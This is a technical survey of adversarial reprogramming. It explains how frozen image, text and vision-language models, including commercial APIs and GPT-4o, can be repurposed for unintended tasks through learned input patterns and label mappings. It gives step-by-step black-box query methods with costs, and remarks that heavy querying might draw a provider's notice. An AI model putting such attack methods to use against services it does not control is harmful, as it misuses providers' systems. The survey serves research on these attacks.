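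They tested four classifiers on six tasks, including two on sentiment, two on topics and two on DNA sequences. For comparison, they trained ordinary text classifiers from scratch. One DNA task was to find the junctions between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, with 2,700 training sequences. A reprogrammed vision transformer scored 95.3% on this task, while the best classifier trained from scratch scored 93.3%. On the other DNA task, which concerned how DNA wraps around a protein, the transformer scored 82.6%, while a network trained from scratch scored 86.8%.

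The text results are weaker evidence of reuse. EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, reached 87.3% on film reviews after reprogramming, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 88.5%. The program also has 768 adjustable values per word, or 7.68 million for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and these could learn which words are positive or negative before the input reaches the image classifier. On the film reviews, the best result of all came from a vision transformer with random weights, so training on photographs contributed nothing there.

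DNA sorting depends more on the order of the letters, and a trained image model did help with it. On the gene-junction task, ResNet 50 scored 94.5% with its trained weights and 48.6% with random ones. The gap was much smaller for Inception V3, which scored 95.1% with trained weights and 91.2% with random ones.

Neekhara and colleagues point out that reprogramming is pointless if the program takes more computation to run than a classifier that does the same job. Their program only looks up image squares in a table. For a sequence of 500 tokens on an ordinary processor, this took 7.9 milliseconds, compared with 161.5 for one of the text networks they trained from scratch. The 7.9 milliseconds doesn't include running the image classifier, which the host does.

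### When one program can serve every image

The same program has to make the model classify pictures of a 1 as "goldfish" and pictures of a 0 as "tench". Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) asked in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* when a single program can do this for all images.

Let δ be the program and gᵢ the list of slopes of the loss for image i with respect to each pixel of the frame. For a small change, the average loss over n images is approximately

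L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δᵀg, where g = (1/n) Σ gᵢ

Each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. To make δᵀg as low as possible, set an entry to −1 where the average slope is positive and to +1 where it is negative. Pixel j then lowers the loss by |gⱼ|, and the best program lowers it by

Σ |gⱼ| = ‖g‖₁

This sum is the L1 norm of the average input gradient. It grows with the number of pixels in the frame and when the slopes for different images have the same signs, since slopes with opposite signs cancel in the average.

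If two images share a two-pixel frame and have slopes of (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.4), the average is (0.3, −0.3), and the program (−1, +1) lowers the loss by about 0.6. If the second image's slopes are (−0.2, 0.4) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.1) and the best program lowers the loss by only 0.2, even though a separate program could lower the loss on each image by 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement as r, the L1 norm of the average gradient divided by the average L1 norm of the individual gradients. It is 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. r equals 1 exactly when no pixel has slopes of opposite sign in different images. Zheng and colleagues write that r equals 1 whenever the gradients are at right angles, which isn't quite correct, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but give an r of 0.5.

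They tested the theory on fourteen combinations of model, source task and target task, with 5,000 training images for each program. Seven of these used AlexNet, an early image classifier, so the differences between them come from the training and the new task rather than the design:

| AlexNet trained on | New task | Accuracy | r before training the program | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
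| ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| nothing (random weights) | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| nothing (random weights) | MNIST | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The other tasks followed a similar pattern. EfficientNet trained on ImageNet reached 98.1% accuracy on Chinese digits and 90.6% on MNIST, but with random weights it did no better than guessing on either.

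The failure on Chinese digits prompted the study. Zheng and colleagues had expected a small network that reads handwritten Chinese digits to be easy to convert to handwritten Arabic ones, but it reached only 19.1% accuracy. AlexNet did little better when they trained it on the same Chinese digits. A source task that resembles the target task evidently isn't enough, and a network trained on a thousand kinds of photographs was far easier to repurpose. They suggest that even a large network learns only a simple function when trained on a small, simple dataset, which limits what a program can make it do.

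Across all fourteen tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with r measured after training. The correlation with r before training wasn't significant, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits had poor accuracy even though r started above 90%. This is probably because a model gives most of the framed images the same label before the program is trained. The slopes then align because they point away from that label, but they contain little information about which label each image should get instead.

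The linear classifier shows the same weakness in the theory. Its average gradient can be large when it gives every image the same wrong label, and a program can lower the loss by making that label rarer. But no program can change the weights the classifier applies to the image. A large ‖g‖₁ therefore means that the loss can fall, but doesn't guarantee that the reprogrammed model will separate the classes. The approximation also assumes small changes or a loss with little curvature, while real programs use the full range of pixel values.

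Englert and Lazić (2022) object in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that agreement after training cannot be used to predict success, because by then the program already exists. This seems right, and it makes r more a description of successful programs than a test users could run in advance. Users can, however, control the size of the frame. When Zheng and colleagues enlarged it from 64 to 224 pixels on a side, EfficientNet's accuracy on MNIST rose from 70.6% to 90.6%.

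### Untrained networks

Both groups of experiments had suggested that a network must learn something before it can be reprogrammed. In the original study, five of the six designs scored between 10% and 45% on MNIST with random weights, while ResNet V2 50 scored 93.3%. The failures surprised Elsayed and colleagues because random networks have a rich structure, and they suggested that badly scaled weights might be the cause.

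Englert and Lazić proved that random weights are no obstacle in principle. Their network has two layers and k units:

N(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼᵀx)

Each wⱼ is a random list of d numbers, one per input, and each aⱼ is randomly positive or negative. The task has two classes, represented by φ, a list of d positive and negative entries of equal magnitude, and its negative, −φ. Each example is the list for its class multiplied by a scale ρ, with the sign of each entry flipped with probability ½ − τ. A small τ makes the classes hard to tell apart.

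A unit is helpful if aⱼ and wⱼᵀφ have the same sign, which means it pushes the output towards the class it responds to. An unhelpful unit pushes the output towards the other class. The proof constructs a program p that adds nothing to the helpful units and subtracts the same amount from each unhelpful one, which keeps the unhelpful units mostly inactive. Such a program exists whenever k ≤ d, because there are at least as many adjustable inputs as conditions to satisfy.

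According to the theorem, expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, provided that the other quantities grow at suitable rates. If the width k grows like dᵃ, the scale ρ must grow no faster than dᵇ for some b < 1 − a/2, and the difficulty 1/τ must increase without limit but no faster than dᶜ for some c < a/2. Increasing the width therefore allows harder tasks but lowers the limit on the scale. For a width of about √d, the scale has to stay below roughly d^0.75 and the difficulty below roughly d^0.25.

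They also proved that training can make reprogramming impossible. Suppose the same kind of network trains indefinitely on data in which examples of the same class point in broadly the same direction and examples of different classes don't. Each unit that remains active then ends up pointing in one of just two directions. For about half of all possible tasks φ, no program can do better than

½ + ½·exp(−2dτ²cos²α)

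where α is the angle between φ and the difference of those two directions. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.05 and cos α = −0.5, this is barely above 50%. Choosing a different output mapping in advance only changes which half of the tasks fail. The result is about idealised two-layer networks, but it fits the poor scores of the networks trained on Chinese digits.

Englert and Lazić's experiments suggest that the earlier failures came from batch normalisation layers, which all six designs they tested contain. These layers rescale values inside the network using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network the averages have default values, so the layers leave the signal unchanged. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing one batch of 50 images of random noise through each network, and then froze everything. They also tried another way of applying the program, in which they enlarged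 the digit to fill the image and blended it with the program, with the digit contributing about 4.6%.

Four of their designs also appear in the original study:

| Design | Trained on ImageNet, Elsayed and colleagues | Random weights, Elsayed and colleagues | Random weights, Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
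| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

These figures refute the general claim that untrained networks resist reprogramming, but the trained models still led by 6 to 23 points. The digits are also easy to classify, and accuracy was lower in several cases on two harder sets of the same format. Englert and Lazić didn't attempt CIFAR-10, where even trained models did poorly. The comparison also changes the normalisation and the blending together, although the blending seems to matter, since it gave better and more reliable results than a frame in their own tests.

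### Two sources of error

A reprogrammed model can perform poorly because its user had too few examples or because no pair of program and mapping would have been good enough. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) separates these two causes for a model that returns a single label. Estimation error is the gap between the pair the user found and the best available pair. Approximation error is the gap between the best available pair and the best possible classifier for the task.

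Their bound on estimation error depends on two counts. Let A be the largest number of different label patterns that the available programs can produce on 2n examples, and B the largest number of ways the available mappings can relabel any one of those patterns. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most

η + 4√6 · √((ln A + ln B + ln(1/δ))/n)

where η is how far the user's training error is above the lowest achievable. A fixed mapping has B = 1, so its term disappears. The formula shows how the need for data grows, but it is too loose to predict accuracy. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and A = B = 1, it allows an error of 54 percentage points, even though the user in that case has only one possible set of answers and can't choose wrongly.

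More examples don't reduce approximation error, which Ye and colleagues show has two parts. The first is the information lost when the model gives the same label to examples that need different answers. If most brain scans come out as "goldfish" whatever the diagnosis, no relabelling can distinguish the diagnoses for those scans. The second is the further loss when the permitted mappings don't include the best relabelling of the model's labels.

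A poor label mapping can greatly reduce accuracy. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) describes an ImageNet model reprogrammed to tell cats from dogs. Its accuracy was 100% when a dog label stood for dogs and a cat label for cats, but 62.5% when the two labels were swapped.

### Comparison with linear probing and fine-tuning

Bahng and colleagues compared reprogramming with linear probing and full fine-tuning on twelve image datasets. Their program was a border 30 pixels wide, with 69,840 adjustable numbers, added on top of the full-size image. On three ordinary image classifiers, reprogramming with arbitrary fixed label mappings averaged 26% to 33% accuracy, compared with 72% to 73% for linear probing and 83% to 85% for full fine-tuning.

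Better mappings close much of this gap. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, collected results for programs trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) under several mappings. One of their models, a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram photographs, was also among the three classifiers, and ten of the datasets are the same. Averaging each method's accuracy over those ten gives:

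| Method | Mean accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Input program, arbitrary fixed mapping | 31.6% | Bahng and colleagues |
| Input program, best statistical mapping | 57.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Input program and trained linear output layer | 73.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear probing | 75.1% | Bahng and colleagues |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.7% | Bahng and colleagues |

The comparison is rough, because the two groups placed their programs differently and trained them for different lengths of time. Li and colleagues also took the reprogramming figures from a 2024 paper by Cai and colleagues. Still, the difference of 42 points between two ways of reading the output is too large for such details to explain. On photographs of pet breeds, accuracy rose from 18.6% with the arbitrary mapping to 83.0% with the statistical one.

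The program may account for little of the 73.8%. Li and colleagues reached 78.7% on the same ten datasets with an improved output mapping and no trained program.

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, is the clear exception. The mapping alone scored 56.5%, while a trained program with a linear output layer scored 85.7%. Linear probing scored 48.0% and full fine-tuning 96.8%. Unlike adding a new last layer, changing the input can recover some of the information a new task needs when the model's features and outputs omit it.

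Reprogramming does much better on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. The user can write the names of the target classes, so there is no need to relabel the outputs. Over the twelve datasets, Bahng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 54.2% with written descriptions alone, 78.2% with a trained program as well, 83.1% with linear probing and 86.9% with full fine-tuning. The program beat the linear probe on satellite images, house numbers (88.4% against 65.4%) and counting objects. It did much worse than the probe on flower species (70.3% against 96.9%), and on food photographs it did slightly worse than the written descriptions alone.

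Programs helped most on datasets that were unlike ImageNet and whose images resembled one another. This is consistent with the first-order theory, in which a single pattern works best if all the images need similar changes.

White-box methods for CLIP are still improving. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) reports gains of 3.0 to 6.3 points over an earlier method, DVP, averaged over eleven datasets with 16 labelled examples per class. The gain was 14 points for classifying car models, where classes differ only in small details.

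A frozen model might also perform better on unfamiliar data, since training can't overwrite its pretrained weights. Bahng and colleagues tested this on tumour detection, using tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. On CLIP, the program scored 89.8%, linear probing 84.9% and fine-tuning 83.3%. On a ResNet 50 trained on ImageNet, the program scored lowest, at 84.5%, compared with 90.2% for linear probing and 88.0% for fine-tuning. Averaged over three tests of this kind, linear probing beat the program on all four models.

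All twelve main datasets had at least 2,800 training images, so the comparison doesn't cover a dataset of about 1,000 brain scans. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that reprogramming does better than fine-tuning when data is scarce because it trains fewer parameters. That reasoning doesn't favor reprogramming over linear probing, because a two-label probe on ResNet 50 needs only 2,049 parameters, about 3% of the number in the 30-pixel border.

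## Finding the input program by queries alone

To train an input program, an API customer lacks only the model's internal gradients, and can estimate their effect with extra queries. Tsai and colleagues showed in 2020 that this could work on commercial services for about $20. But each estimate is extremely noisy, and a larger retest in 2026 found that the approach can take hundreds of millions of queries and often adds little accuracy.

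### The factor that the API hides

Write F for the score vector that the model returns and X_adv for the target image with the program added. For one image, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to the program's adjustable numbers W as

∂L/∂W = (Jᵀ · ∂L/∂F) ⊙ (1 − P²) ⊙ M, where J = ∂F/∂X_adv

As in the white-box attack, the customer knows the program P and the mask M. The customer can compute ∂L/∂F, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score, from the returned scores. For L = −ln p, this derivative is −1/p for the label that stands for the correct answer and 0 for every other label.

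The hidden factor, J, contains the slope of each score with respect to each pixel value. For a model with 1,000 labels and 299 × 299 colour images, that is about 268 million slopes.

Training needs only one slope per adjustable value, not J itself. A 200 × 200 brain scan copied into all three colour channels fills 120,000 of the image's 268,203 values, leaving the program 148,203 adjustable values. Measuring their slopes one at a time would take about 3 million queries for a single update on a batch of 20 scans and cost $5,900 at $2 per thousand.

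### Random changes in place of gradients

Black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR), the method that Tsai and colleagues introduced, changes all the values at once. The form of the program is the same as in the original white-box attack. Each update goes as follows:

1. Query the model with the current program and compute the loss L(W).
2. Draw a random direction U, a list of d numbers whose squares sum to one, where d is the number of adjustable values.
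3. Query again with W + βU, where β is a small constant (0.01 in their experiments). The change in the loss divided by β is the slope along U.
4. Turn that slope into an estimate of the whole gradient: g = d · [(L(W + βU) − L(W))/β] · U.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for q directions, average the estimates and move W a small step against the average.

All q directions share the query in step 1, so each image costs q + 1 queries per update.

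The factor d compensates for measuring the slope along only one direction. Suppose a program has only two adjustable numbers, so d = 2, and the true gradient is (2, 1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the estimate is d × slope × direction = 2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). This has the right signs but puts too much weight on the second number. Along (0.8, −0.6), the slope is 1 and the estimate is (1.6, −1.2). The average of the two estimates is (2, 1), the true gradient.

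Two directions at right angles are enough here because there are only two numbers to find. With 148,203 numbers, recovering the gradient exactly would take 148,203 such directions, which requires no fewer queries than measuring each slope separately. BAR uses far fewer directions, so its estimate of the gradient is inexact.

### How noisy the estimates are

For the autism task, Tsai and colleagues estimated the gradient from 25 random directions per update. In d dimensions, q random directions capture on average q/d of the gradient's squared length, which here is 25/148,203, or about 0.017%. The estimate is typically 89.3 degrees from the true gradient, or nearly perpendicular to it. Capturing half of the squared length would take about 74,000 directions.

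The estimate is also typically about 77 times as long as the true gradient (a factor of √(d/q)), and nearly all of the excess is random. The step size therefore has to be small, or the noise would move the program far in random directions.

Training can still progress because the random parts of successive updates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small useful parts add up. This takes many updates, each of which costs money. Increasing q gives better updates but fewer of them for the same price. In experiments with a ResNet 50 on three medical tasks, Tsai and colleagues found that accuracy was low with 15 directions, rose with more, and then levelled off.

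### What a training run costs

The number of queries is the number of updates × the batch size × (q + 1). When Tsai and colleagues repurposed their Custom Vision traffic-sign classifier for autism classification, they used 930 training scans. The query counts correspond to one pass through those scans, at $2 per thousand queries:

| Directions (q) | Queries | Price | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 930 × 2 = 1,860 | $3.72 | 48.15% |
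| 5 | 930 × 6 = 5,580 | $11.16 | 62.34% |
| 10 | 930 × 11 = 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.80% |

One pass in batches of 20 is about 47 updates. With ten directions each, the whole run explored about 465 directions, or 0.3% of the number of free values if the images were 299 pixels on a side. It is surprising that such a limited search worked at all. One possible reason is that many different programs work for a task with two classes, so the search only had to find one of them. Another is that the choice of labels accounted for much of the result. The run with one direction is some evidence against this explanation, since it also mapped labels to diagnoses but did no better than guessing.

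These prices cover one successful run. They leave out any runs used to choose a step size, as well as the query that every new scan needs once the program is in use.

### BAR's results on medical images

Tsai and colleagues also ran BAR on three ImageNet classifiers on their own computers, using only the models' outputs. Because they had the models locally, they could compare BAR with a program trained on true gradients. The tasks were autism classification, grading eye damage from diabetes on a five-point scale, and sorting skin lesions into seven types.

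| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | BAR | Program trained with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet 50 | 52.88% | 70.33% | 72.99% |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 52.10% | 70.10% | 72.30% |
| Eye damage | ResNet 50 | 76.63% | 79.33% | 80.48% |
| Eye damage | Inception V3 | 74.20% | 74.33% | 76.42% |
| Eye damage | DenseNet 121 | 71.29% | 72.33% | 75.22% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | 76.90% | 81.71% | 82.05% |
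| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 68.63% | 80.20% | 82.01% |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet 121 | 68.88% | 78.33% | 80.76% |

BAR came within three points of the gradient-trained program in every row, despite the noise. Two other design choices helped. One was to let several ImageNet labels stand for each diagnosis, chosen by how often the model already gave those labels to images with that diagnosis. Choosing labels this way added about 3 to 5 points over choosing them at random.

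The other was the focal loss, which multiplies −ln p by (1 − p)² and by a weight that is larger for rare classes. The squared factor is 0.25 for an example with p = 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.9, so training concentrates on examples that the model still gets wrong. The focal loss improved BAR by another 3 to 5 points, but made less difference when true gradients were available.

The comparison with fine-tuning is much less convincing. On the autism data, fine-tuning did barely better than always answering "no autism", so BAR's 17-point lead mainly reflects the baseline's failure. Two specialised methods from the autism literature scored 65.40% and 69.40%, and BAR beat the better one by less than a point. Tsai and colleagues describe a single fine-tuning recipe, with one learning rate and 50 passes through the data. A different learning rate might have changed the result considerably.

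The autism figures are also odd. The fine-tuned ResNet 50 correctly classified 54.13% of people with autism (its sensitivity) and 54.70% of people without it (its specificity), but its accuracy is lower than both. On a single test set, accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. Averaging over ten similar test sets should hardly change that, yet four of the eight rows for ResNet 50 and Inception V3 have the same problem.

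On eye damage, BAR beat fine-tuning by 2.7 points with ResNet 50 but by only 0.1 and 1.0 points with the other two models. BAR's advantage is clearer in the skin results, but about 70% of the original skin images belong to one class. If the test set kept that proportion, a classifier that always predicted the most common lesion would have beaten two of the three fine-tuned models.

### BAR on commercial services

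On Clarifai's five-label content-moderation service, BAR reached 67.32% accuracy on the autism task with 23,800 queries, for $23.04. On the two-label safe-for-work service, it reached 65.70% for $23.20. BAR also used the moderation service to grade eye damage, with 72.75% accuracy for $31.68. Tsai and colleagues used a random label mapping in these tests to save queries, so a better mapping might have raised the scores.

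The autism scores are imprecise because the test set had only 104 scans. At an accuracy of 67%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the scores are above chance, but small differences between them could easily be noise. Raising q from 15 to 25 on the moderation service improved accuracy by 2.2 points, or about two scans. For the best Microsoft run, the paper's table gives 67.80% and its text gives 69.15%, a difference of one to two scans.

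Nothing in these results suggests that a traffic-sign or content-moderation model is a good starting point for classifying brain scans.

### When the service returns only a label

BAR needs scores, because the estimated slope is usually zero when a service returns a single label. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) had already presented an attack for text with both a white-box version and a black-box version that uses only labels, although Tsai and colleagues describe it as needing white-box access.

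Their program replaces each token of the target text with a word from the hosted classifier's vocabulary. It uses five neighbouring tokens to assign a probability to every possible replacement, then draws one according to these probabilities. The customer sends the resulting sequence s to the classifier and records a reward r(s), which is +1 if the returned label stands for the right answer and −1 otherwise. The customer trains the program to raise the average reward.

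Let π(s) be the probability that the program produces the sequence s. The average reward is the sum of π(s)·r(s) over all sequences, and since ∇π = π∇ln π, its gradient is

Σ r(s)·∇π(s) = Σ π(s)·r(s)·∇ln π(s)

The right-hand side is the average of r(s)·∇ln π(s) over sequences that the program draws. The hosted classifier affects only r(s), which the customer reads from the returned label. The customer can compute the gradient ∇ln π(s) from their own program, without differentiating through the classifier. This method is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error.

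Suppose a program chooses between "who" and "city" with equal probability, and a number θ controls the choice through the logistic function, so that a higher θ favours "who". The slope of ln π is then 0.5 when the program draws "who" and −0.5 when it draws "city". The update to θ is proportional to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if "who" leads to the right label, and to −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 if "city" leads to a wrong one, so both outcomes make "who" more likely next time.

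Neekhara and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of classifier, source task and target task. In one, a network trained to sort questions by type was reprogrammed to identify which of five languages a surname came from, with 93.5% accuracy. Across all fifteen, the label-only attack averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a program trained with gradients. The gap ranged from under 2 to almost 27 percentage points.

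In three of the fifteen cases, the black-box program was not worth using, because a simple one-layer network trained from scratch did better and needs little compute to run locally. The attack also needed careful tuning, and the customer had to know the classifier's vocabulary. When that vocabulary was large, Neekhara and colleagues limited the program to the 1,000 most common words to reduce the choices to explore.

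### BlackVIP's two-sided estimate

Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, returned to images and to services that provide scores. They reported that BAR's estimates were inaccurate in practice and replaced them with

ĝ = [(L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)) / 2c] · Δ⁻¹

where φ is the list of adjustable numbers, c is a small constant and Δ is a random list, for example of +1s and −1s. Δ⁻¹ inverts each entry of Δ. The method dates from the 1990s and is known as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It takes two queries per image, one on each side of the current program.

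Measuring the loss on both sides removes most of the error from curvature. If the loss is φ² and φ = 1, the true slope is 2. With a step of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1, while the two-sided estimate is (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2.

This doesn't solve the larger problem that testing one direction gives almost no information about thousands of others. Oh and colleagues therefore reduced the number of values to learn. A pretrained image encoder on the customer's computer turns each image into features, and a small trainable network turns those features into a pattern that covers the whole image. The method trains about 9,000 values, compared with 37,000 for BAR in the same experiments. The pattern is different for every image, unlike the usual input program.

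BlackVIP also gives its updates momentum, which means that each one carries over part of the previous step:

m ← βm − a·ĝ(φ + βm), then φ ← φ + m

Here β sets how much of the last step to keep (it is unrelated to BAR's β), and a is the step size. The customer estimates the slope at the point where momentum is about to carry the program, which corrects bad steps sooner. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs of ten kinds of land use, this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%.

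Oh and colleagues tested BlackVIP on CLIP with 16 training images per class. Over fourteen datasets, CLIP averaged 57.6% accuracy with written class names alone, 61.4% with BAR, 64.0% with BlackVIP and 71.1% with a program trained with gradients. BlackVIP improved on the class names alone in thirteen of them, but 84% of its total gain came from the three datasets for house numbers, satellite photographs and counting objects. The average improvement on the other eleven was about 1.3 points.

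They also claim that 10,000 queries, costing $12 at Clarifai's prices, can roughly double CLIP's accuracy. This can be true only on tasks where CLIP's accuracy starts out low. On pet breeds, for example, it already scores 89%.

### The 2026 retest

Zhang and colleagues retested both methods in April 2026, using the official BlackVIP code and its recommended settings. They were promoting a competing method, which trains a local model on the service's answers. But their BlackVIP scores on CLIP are close to the original ones (73.3% against 73.1% on satellite photographs, for example), so they don't seem to have handicapped BlackVIP there.

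The first two rows of this table give averages over ten datasets, and their query counts are totals for all ten. The other rows are for EuroSAT with 160 training images and 8,100 test images. Query counts and costs include testing.

| Hosted model | No program | BAR | BlackVIP | Program trained with gradients | Queries or cost, BAR | Queries or cost, BlackVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16 images per class | 57.2% | 61.4% | 62.9% | 74.4% | 613 million | 754 million |
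| ViT-B/16, full training sets | n/a | 20.4% | 34.8% | 56.8% | 1.7 billion | 2.6 billion |
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 34.1% | 39.4% | 91.3% | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 59.1% | 60.1% | unknown | $72.20 | $101.00 |
| Clarifai | n/a | 68.1% | 72.1% | unknown | $48.10 | $67.30 |

ViT-B/16 is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and LLaVA is an open model that answers questions about images. The ViT and Clarifai rows have no score without a program because those models have fixed labels that don't match the new tasks.

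On CLIP, the two methods used about 37,000 and 45,000 queries for every training image. Nearly all of BlackVIP's improvement again came from the datasets of house numbers and satellite photographs. On the other eight datasets, BlackVIP gained 0.6 points on average. Training with gradients gained three times as much overall, using about 1/45 as many passes through the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried LLM-Opt, which searches for better text prompts for CLIP instead of better pixels. It uses GPT-4 to write new prompts, based on earlier ones that scored well or badly. LLM-Opt averaged 54.5%, which is worse than CLIP on its own. It used 5 billion CLIP queries, and GPT-4 cost about $110 more.

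On the ImageNet classifier, both methods scored far below the 56.8% that gradients achieved. The gap is far larger than in BAR's medical tests. Even on satellite photographs, BAR scored 43.1% and a gradient-trained program 96.7%. BAR's early results therefore don't generalise to other models and tasks. BlackVIP also needs a pretrained encoder on the customer's computer, and the customer may be better off using that encoder directly. A gradient-trained program on the local encoder alone averaged 45.3%, over 10 points more than BlackVIP got from the larger hosted model, without any queries.

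That advice doesn't apply to CLIP. On the CLIP tasks, a locally reprogrammed classifier averaged 38.2%, while CLIP scored 57.2% with no training.

The retest also gives mixed evidence on what makes a query-based method work. BlackVIP trains a quarter as many numbers as BAR and measures slopes using points on both sides of the current setting, so its slope estimates should be more accurate. BlackVIP did better on average, but BAR scored higher on the satellite photographs with CLIP, by 77.3% to 73.3%.

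### Why GPT-4o barely responds

On GPT-4o, BlackVIP's gain of 0.7 points is about what random variation in the test images could produce, and BAR lost 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness to small changes in the input. They show GPT-4o a photograph of an artichoke flower with and without a learned pattern. When the pattern is present, GPT-4o mentions the alteration but still describes the flower's features and names it correctly. If a pattern doesn't change the answer, the customer can't use small changes to the pattern to work out how to improve it.

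This explanation is plausible, but one photograph is thin evidence for it, and the experiment allows at least two others.

The confidence scores may have been too coarse, and could have hidden GPT-4o's response to small changes in the image. In this test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class, and it didn't return its internal probabilities. A model that writes "0.8" for one image will probably write "0.8" again after a tiny change, even if its internal probabilities have moved. Any randomness in how it writes the numbers would add noise.

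The search may also have been too short. GPT-4o cost about 0.18 cents per image, so the $57.60 spent training BAR paid for about 32,000 queries, and the $86.40 spent training BlackVIP paid for about 48,000. That is 200 to 300 queries per training image, less than a hundredth of what the same methods used on CLIP. At the CLIP rate, training BlackVIP on GPT-4o would have needed about 7 million queries and cost around $13,000. Few customers would pay that much, and so many similar queries could attract the provider's attention.

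LLaVA helps to separate these possibilities because its weights are public, so researchers can train a pattern for it with gradients, which only OpenAI could do for GPT-4o. BAR and BlackVIP used one to ten million queries on LLaVA and still scored below the unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added patterns disturb the delicate match between LLaVA's image and language components. But a pattern trained with gradients raised LLaVA's accuracy from 40.1% to 91.3%, so good programs exist for a model of this kind, and the query-based search failed to find them.

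Clarifai was the exception among the commercial tests, with both methods reaching about 70% on ten classes, compared with about 10% for guessing. They used the same number of queries that had produced no gain on GPT-4o. Clarifai's service is a conventional classifier that returns numerical scores, the kind of model BAR was designed for. It isn't clear how much the learned pattern contributed, since the table has no score for a good label mapping without the pattern.

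Query-based reprogramming still works to some extent on older kinds of service. The evidence that it fails on newer ones comes from two models and one dataset, and GPT-4o is no longer a recent model. Neither the BAR nor the BlackVIP team seems to have published a reply.

### Fewer queries

Newer methods mostly try to learn fewer values. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) combine this with a less variable gradient estimate. Over more than 13 tasks, they report about 6% higher accuracy from few examples and 48% better query efficiency than the best competing method.

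*ZOMP* (Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of values during training. The search starts with the simplest possible set of changes and adds more as it uses up its budget, while keeping its momentum. With 5,000 loss queries, ZOMP averaged 68.2% over 13 datasets with 16 examples per class, 6.0 points more than ZIP. If each loss query covers a batch of images, a service that charges per image would bill for more than 5,000 images.

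That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of queries in the CLIP retest, but ZOMP requires access that ordinary services don't give. It inserts its learned values inside the model, at several layers of both the image and text components, and reads back only the loss. Using only the loss saves memory for someone who runs the model themselves, because nothing has to be stored for backpropagation.

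A customer who receives full score vectors may not need a long search. Without a trained program, Li and colleagues' method queries the model only once per training image. On a ResNet-18, a better label mapping based on the model's first responses beat a weaker mapping combined with a long search for a program.

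## Reading a new task from the model's ordinary outputs

A classifier spreads its scores over the labels it was trained on, even when none of them fits the image. The scores still vary with the image, so a full score vector can separate classes that the model never learned. Customers can fit a small classifier to the scores to recognize these new classes. On public models, this works about as well as linear probing, but nobody seems to have tested the best version on a commercial service.

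### Information in the wrong labels

ImageNet has no label for the osteospermum, a flower that resembles a daisy. When Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, ran an ImageNet classifier on a photograph of one, "daisy" and "sea urchin" both got high scores. For aeroplanes, "great white shark" and "hammerhead" were useful labels. Both are incorrect, but they can still help identify aeroplanes if the classifier seldom assigns them to pictures of trucks and frogs.

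The earliest output mappings pair each target class with one source label and ignore the rest. A random mapping assigns these labels arbitrarily and relies on the input program to alter images so that the model predicts the assigned labels.

A frequency-based mapping uses the model's own predictions to match source labels to target classes. The user sends in the training images and counts how often each source label comes top for each target class. The user then pairs the label and class with the highest count, removes both from the table, and repeats. Because each label can be used only once, a class can end up with a poor match. In one of the tests by Cai and colleagues, "moving van" was the best label for both trucks and cars, but trucks had the higher count, so cars got another label.

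Training the input program changes the model's predictions, so the counts go out of date. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) therefore redo the counts after every pass through the data. On a dataset of flowers, this method paired the spear thistle with "cardoon", a plant of similar colour and shape.

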